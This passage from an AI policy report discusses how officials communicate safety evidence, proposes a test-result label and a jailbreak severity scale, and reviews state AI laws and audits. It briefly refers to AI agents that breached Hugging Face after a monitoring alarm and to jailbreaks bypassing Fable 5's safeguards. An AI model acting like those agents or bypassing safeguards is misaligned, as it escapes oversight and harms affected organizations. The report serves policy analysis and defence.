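"There is no evidence of harm" can mean that researchers looked carefully and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. Listeners can't tell which from the phrase alone. Saying "no evidence" can also cause alarm. In April 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote that there was no evidence that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected from a second infection. Scientists had not yet had time to find out, but many people thought the WHO meant that recovery gave no protection. A day later the WHO clarified that it expected most infected people to develop some protection.

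There is little experimental research on how people interpret the phrase "no evidence", so the case against it rests mainly on its ambiguity and on episodes like this one. An official can avoid the problem by saying what researchers did. "No evidence" could describe both "Nobody has tested this yet" and "A trial with 153 people found no significant difference", but those two statements give very different impressions.

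The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises officials against over-reassurance in its manual *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*. It reasons that the public will more readily accept a high estimate of harm that officials later lower than a low one they later raise. The BSE case fits this advice, and so does part of Kreps and Kriner's study. But the advice comes largely from crisis managers' experience. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues support being open about uncertainty, which is different from starting with a high estimate.

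Starting with an alarming warning instead of reassurance can also do harm. In October 1995, Britain's drug safety committee warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The warning was accurate, but the increase was only from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

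The pill warning and the US government's comparison of DeepSeek agents with American ones both gave a ratio without the underlying rates. Officials who have been criticized for false reassurance may be tempted to overcorrect by making every risk sound as large as possible, but people can also stop listening to those who raise false alarms.

### How far this applies to AI

None of these studies tested a claim about the safety of an AI model, so applying them to AI requires some caution. The closest parallel to an AI lab in the older cases may be the Meat and Livestock Commission, which gave safety information about a product it was promoting. But ministers could also consult scientists with no commercial interest in beef about BSE, whereas ministers assessing a new model's safety often depend on tests by the company that sells it.

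People may discount what a company says about its own product, but a government that repeats the claim adds its own authority. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did this when he announced that the government had approved Fable 5. If a serious flaw had appeared the following week, it would have damaged trust in the next statements about AI from both the government and Anthropic.

Reassurance about AI can also become outdated without anyone making a mistake. If an energy minister had reassured power companies in April because Mythos Preview had failed UK AISI's industrial simulation, the minister would have had to retract that reassurance in May, when a newer version succeeded. METR's agreement that the risk from Anthropic's models was low could become outdated in the same way.

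Hospital staff might also interpret an AI model's minor mistakes the way L'Aquila's residents reportedly interpreted the last two shocks. If a ministry has told hospitals that a model makes only minor mistakes, staff who notice one may take it as confirmation and not report it. The ministry would then not hear about a series of such mistakes, which could be the first sign of a more serious problem.

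Labs also often brief officials first, whereas Van der Bles and colleagues studied members of the public. An official who relaxes can affect many more people than a resident who stays indoors. A banking regulator reassured by a private briefing, for example, might stop pressing hundreds of banks to fix their software. Such an effect would also be harder to trace. Italian courts could examine what De Bernardinis had said on the record and ask who had heard it, but outsiders seldom know what a lab told a regulator in private.

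Reversals have already happened with AI. In June 2026, Anthropic called Fable 5 safe for general use, and the US government restricted the model and then announced its approval, all within three weeks. Some people may have concluded that the first reassurance was false, and others that the alarm was false. Either conclusion could make people less likely to believe the next warning or reassurance, though nobody appears to have measured this.

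UK AISI's April report on Mythos shows that a government body can describe a dangerous model without promising safety or predicting disaster. AISI acknowledged the limits of its tests and gave organizations security advice that did not depend on the exact results.

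## Reporting and review rules that make evidence harder to misread

UK AISI chose to publish the limits of its Mythos tests along with the scores. Labs and ministries can usually leave such limits out, and an official who repeats a result has no duty to mention them. Legislators, companies and researchers have proposed rules to change this, and three US states have passed some. Much of the evidence that such rules work comes from other fields.

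### A standard label for test results

In December 2025, four US senators asked eight AI companies for timely and consistent disclosures, calling system cards the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025). Nutrition labels let shoppers compare products because every manufacturer has to give the same quantities for a stated serving, but system cards have no common format.

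A similar label for a safety test would need five entries. Suppose a lab announces that its model "blocks 99.5% of ransomware requests". The table shows what the full label might contain.

| Entry | Example | Misreading it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This version rarely writes usable ransomware for someone who asks directly | The model is safe |
| Test conditions | 600 unrelated requests, filters on, one attempt each, no jailbreaks | The model would also resist a skilled attacker |
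| Comparison with existing tools | A free, downloadable model complied with 40% of the same requests | Each failure gives criminals something new |
| Uncertainty | Three failures in 600, or 0.5%, with a 95% range of 0.1% to 1.5% | The rate is exactly 0.5% |
| What would change the conclusion | More than 12 failures, a limit the lab set before the test | Almost any score would have been acceptable |

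The uncertainty entry has the most research behind it. Giving a numerical range reduces trust only slightly, but people tend to overlook how wide the range is, so a label should state how many failures each end would mean in practice. If customers sent 10 million requests like those in the test, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures and a rate of 1.5% would mean 150,000.

Setting a limit in advance prevents a lab from deciding afterwards that a bad score was acceptable. Drug regulators expect companies to name a trial's main outcome beforehand for a similar reason. If the limit were published, readers would also know what result should change their minds. OpenAI's report on o3 gave no such limit for its biology tests. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report partly addresses this by listing four ways its assessment could be wrong, including that abilities might change suddenly as models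 grow.

Most of the label would cost a lab very little, because its staff already have the numbers. The number of attempts and failures rarely reveals anything an attacker could use. Comparisons are more expensive, especially if they require volunteers, and companies have not agreed on what to compare a model with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called this an open question in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The choice affects the result, because a model that looks dangerous compared with a search engine can look harmless compared with a rival model.

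### Rating a whole body of evidence

Officials often have to combine several tests of unequal quality. Health policy has established methods for judging whether evidence is credible and for combining studies that may conflict. AI policy is only beginning to develop methods for either task. The International AI Safety Report already combines some of the evidence, but the field has no common scale for rating credibility.

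The best-known scale in health is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which the World Health Organization and many other bodies use. Reviewers gather all the studies on one outcome, such as deaths from a disease, and rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

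- flaws in how researchers ran the studies;
- results that disagree with one another;
- people, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in question;
- estimates too imprecise to be useful;
- signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished.

They can raise it if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

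Active Site's laboratory trial shows how this might work for AI. Suppose a minister asks whether today's models help novices make a virus. The trial was randomized, so its evidence starts as high-certainty. It drops one level for imprecision, because the confidence interval was very wide, and another because the trial tested models from mid-2025 rather than today's. The minister would then hear that there was "low-certainty evidence of little or no effect", which is harder to mistake for proof that AI gives no help.

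GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation, which depends on benefits, harms and costs as well. A panel can strongly recommend a cheap precaution against a deadly risk even if the evidence is weak. With a similar separation in AI policy, officials could acknowledge that they know little and still recommend action.

Medicine's ranking of methods doesn't transfer easily to AI safety, where most evidence comes from benchmarks, red-teaming and staged experiments that have no obvious place in that ranking. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Governor Newsom's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition of evidence that includes simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases, because the science of AI evaluation is immature. Reviewers who applied GRADE, medicine's system for rating evidence,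 too strictly might rate nearly all evidence about AI "very low", and officials could take that as a reason to ignore it.

Reviews are also slow. Labs released much stronger models within months of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, so ratings would need an expiry date or a list of the models they cover. Ratings might still help officials like those in Spohn and colleagues' survey, who gave little attention to method. Spohn and colleagues did not test whether a rating would have changed that.

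### A severity scale for jailbreaks

On 30 June 2026, as the dispute over Fable 5 ended, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws.

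In a fuller draft, published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic named it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, which is only informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
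- breadth, or how many different attacks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a model write attack code for a flaw in hospital booking software. The code is as good as an expert's, and no public tool can produce it, so the jailbreak gets the maximum score of 4 for capability gain. The jailbreak works on only one flaw, so it scores 0 for breadth. One prompt is enough, so it scores high for ease of weaponization. The researcher has told only the developer, so it scores 0 for discoverability.

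The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. Here the two zeros keep the total low, but assessors might raise the level if many hospitals used the software and the flaw was very hard to find. If someone posted the prompt online, the discoverability score would go up, although the model hadn't changed. But if free scanning tools could already do the same thing, the capability gain would be 0, and the jailbreak would be CJS-0 no matter how many people had the prompt.

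Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that did so today would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bypass implies little or no capability gain, while the officials' account implies a score near the top for both capability gain and breadth. Using the scale in June would have shown both sides what they needed to test, though not which account was right.

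Because the scale measures how much danger a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, the same jailbreak will score lower as other companies release stronger models, even if attackers as a group can do more damage than before. A lab could therefore benefit from its competitors' weak safeguards. A government would need other evidence to judge the total danger.

The firms drafting the scale will also have their own products rated on it. They have an interest in choosing generous comparisons, and a low rating could keep a model on sale. The rule against lowering a calculated score limits assessors' discretion, but they can still choose low scores to begin with. As a partial remedy, CAISI or UK AISI could publish their own jailbreak ratings alongside the labs', as NIST has often done with CVSS ratings of software flaws. They would need the working technique, which labs have good reason to share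 with as few people as possible.

The scale remains an industry proposal. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government set standards instead. Within six months, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and security and health agencies would publish hazard levels modelled partly on the safety levels for biology laboratories. These levels would rate whole models and set the safeguards required at each level.

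A severity scale is useful only if people report jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports that most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. It praises Anthropic's programme for Fable 5, which lets anyone submit a hacking jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and report it to other affected companies. But the programme doesn't pay researchers or cover jailbreaks that help with biological weapons.

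In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) propose a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a central office to pass reports to every affected developer. If several companies did find the Fable 5 workaround, as an official said, the government could have compared reports in the same format to check whether they described the same technique.

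### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most advanced AI models. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Goodwin (2025) describes it as a less strict successor to the bill Newsom had vetoed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three laws share a core template. The laws' main duties apply to large developers. New York's deadline and start date below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

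| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report for new models | The same kinds of document | The same kinds of document |
| Who receives reports of critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | State regulators | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
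| Usual deadline for those reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, starting in 2028 |

California and Illinois also require large developers to send state authorities summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement could cover models that a company never releases, such as the OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face breach. But the threshold for a catastrophe is high. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* refers to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

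SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could deter a lab from exaggerating what a clean test result shows, but it doesn't apply to policymakers who exaggerate the result themselves.

Reporting deadlines apply only to events that count as incidents. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under that heading. If the monitoring alarm on 27 June had counted, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but California's 15-day deadline would not have. With a short deadline, the first report will often be wrong, as Hugging Face's early guesses about its attacker were, so officials should treat it as provisional.

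Most of these reports will stay out of public view. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public-records law. The state can pass reports to legislators, the governor and the federal government, but it must first consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The exemption probably makes companies more candid, and it keeps dangerous details from attackers. But if an official misdescribes a report, outside experts won't be able to check the description against the report itself.

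Supporters see the laws partly as a way to collect evidence. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence needed for later regulation. Incident reports can show what has gone wrong, but not how often, unless the state also knows how widely people use each model. A company that looks harder for problems will report more of them, so officials could easily conclude that the most careful lab is the most dangerous.

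Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that parts of the European Union's AI Act, like the California and New York laws, generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

### What an audit can show

Illinois is the first US state to require annual audits of large AI developers by independent third parties. Latham & Watkins calls them compliance audits. An auditor can catch a lab that promised to test every model for biological risks and skipped one. But checking compliance doesn't establish whether the tests were any good, and a lab can follow its own framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

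How much such an audit reveals depends on what the lab promised. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision. A lab that has promised only to consider a pause can pass an audit by discussing one. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without breaking their promises.

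A headline saying that a lab had "passed its state safety audit" would be accurate but could still mislead. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring auditors to state the audit's scope in the first sentence of their summary and to list promises too vague to check. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, by contrast, assess whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, which takes scarcer expertise and much more access than a compliance check.

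Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to recheck their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

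States could copy the practice of randomly assigning auditors and paying them centrally for AI audits, though few organizations have the skills to do them. Rechecking the audits would be harder, because no instrument measures an AI model's safety the way a probe measures smoke. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing permanent independent examiners inside the labs, as the government does with large banks. The examiners would see decisions as companies make them, but they might come to share the views of people they work beside for years.

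Labs could also shape the standards that auditors apply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body without government oversight, perhaps by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies know their models best, so a body without them might write rules that don't work. But if states adopted the new body's audit standards, the companies would in effect be writing the rules for their own audits.

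### Records of briefings, opposing experts and technical staff

None of the three state laws would have required a record of what General Rudd told Senator Warner about Mythos, or what Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about Fable 5. The US Federal Communications Commission already has a rule for similar conversations. In many of its proceedings, anyone who lobbies its decision-makers in person must file a public summary of the evidence and arguments, usually within two business days. Companies can ask to keep sensitive parts confidential.

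A similar rule for AI briefings could require a short note listing the model, the test, the main claim and the people present. The lab and the officials would both have to approve the wording, which would expose misunderstandings such as the one over "hours, not weeks" before anyone repeated them in public. For classified tests, the note could go to the relevant congressional committees instead. The commission's rule exists mainly to make its proceedings fair to all sides, so its long use is not evidence that such notes make officials more accurate. The rule could also push candid conversations onto the telephone unless it covered calls too.

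Closed sessions can also include a dissenting expert. Since 2015, the secret court that oversees US intelligence surveillance has been able to call on outside advisers with security clearances, including some for technical questions. Before then, it usually heard only from the government. For AI briefings, an agency could keep a list of cleared specialists with no financial ties to the labs and have one attend each session to question the evidence. The specialist would need to see the test data beforehand to offer much more than general scepticism.

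Such people would be hard to find, because many of those who know advanced models best work for the labs, own shares in them or depend on them for access. An agency would also have to avoid always choosing the same kind of critic, whether someone who thinks every warning is marketing or someone who thinks every model is about to escape. It would need to draw up the list in advance, because in an emergency the specialist might have to join by phone within the hour.

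Legislators could also hire more people who can read a system card. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when Congress cut off its funding. The office wrote detailed studies of subjects such as nuclear weapons and genetic engineering under a board with equal numbers from each party. Critics said the studies often arrived too late to affect a vote. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since expanded its own technology assessments. The British Parliament has had a science and technology office since 1989.

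A small team that could answer a committee's questions about AI within two days would probably be more useful than one that spent two years on a long study. Before a hearing, it could find the number of trials behind a lab's headline figure and suggest a follow-up question in case the witness avoided the first. It might influence more votes than one would expect from its size, since legislators tend to follow colleagues who sit on the relevant committee. Its mistakes would spread the same way, so it should publish its unclassified notes for outside experts to correct.
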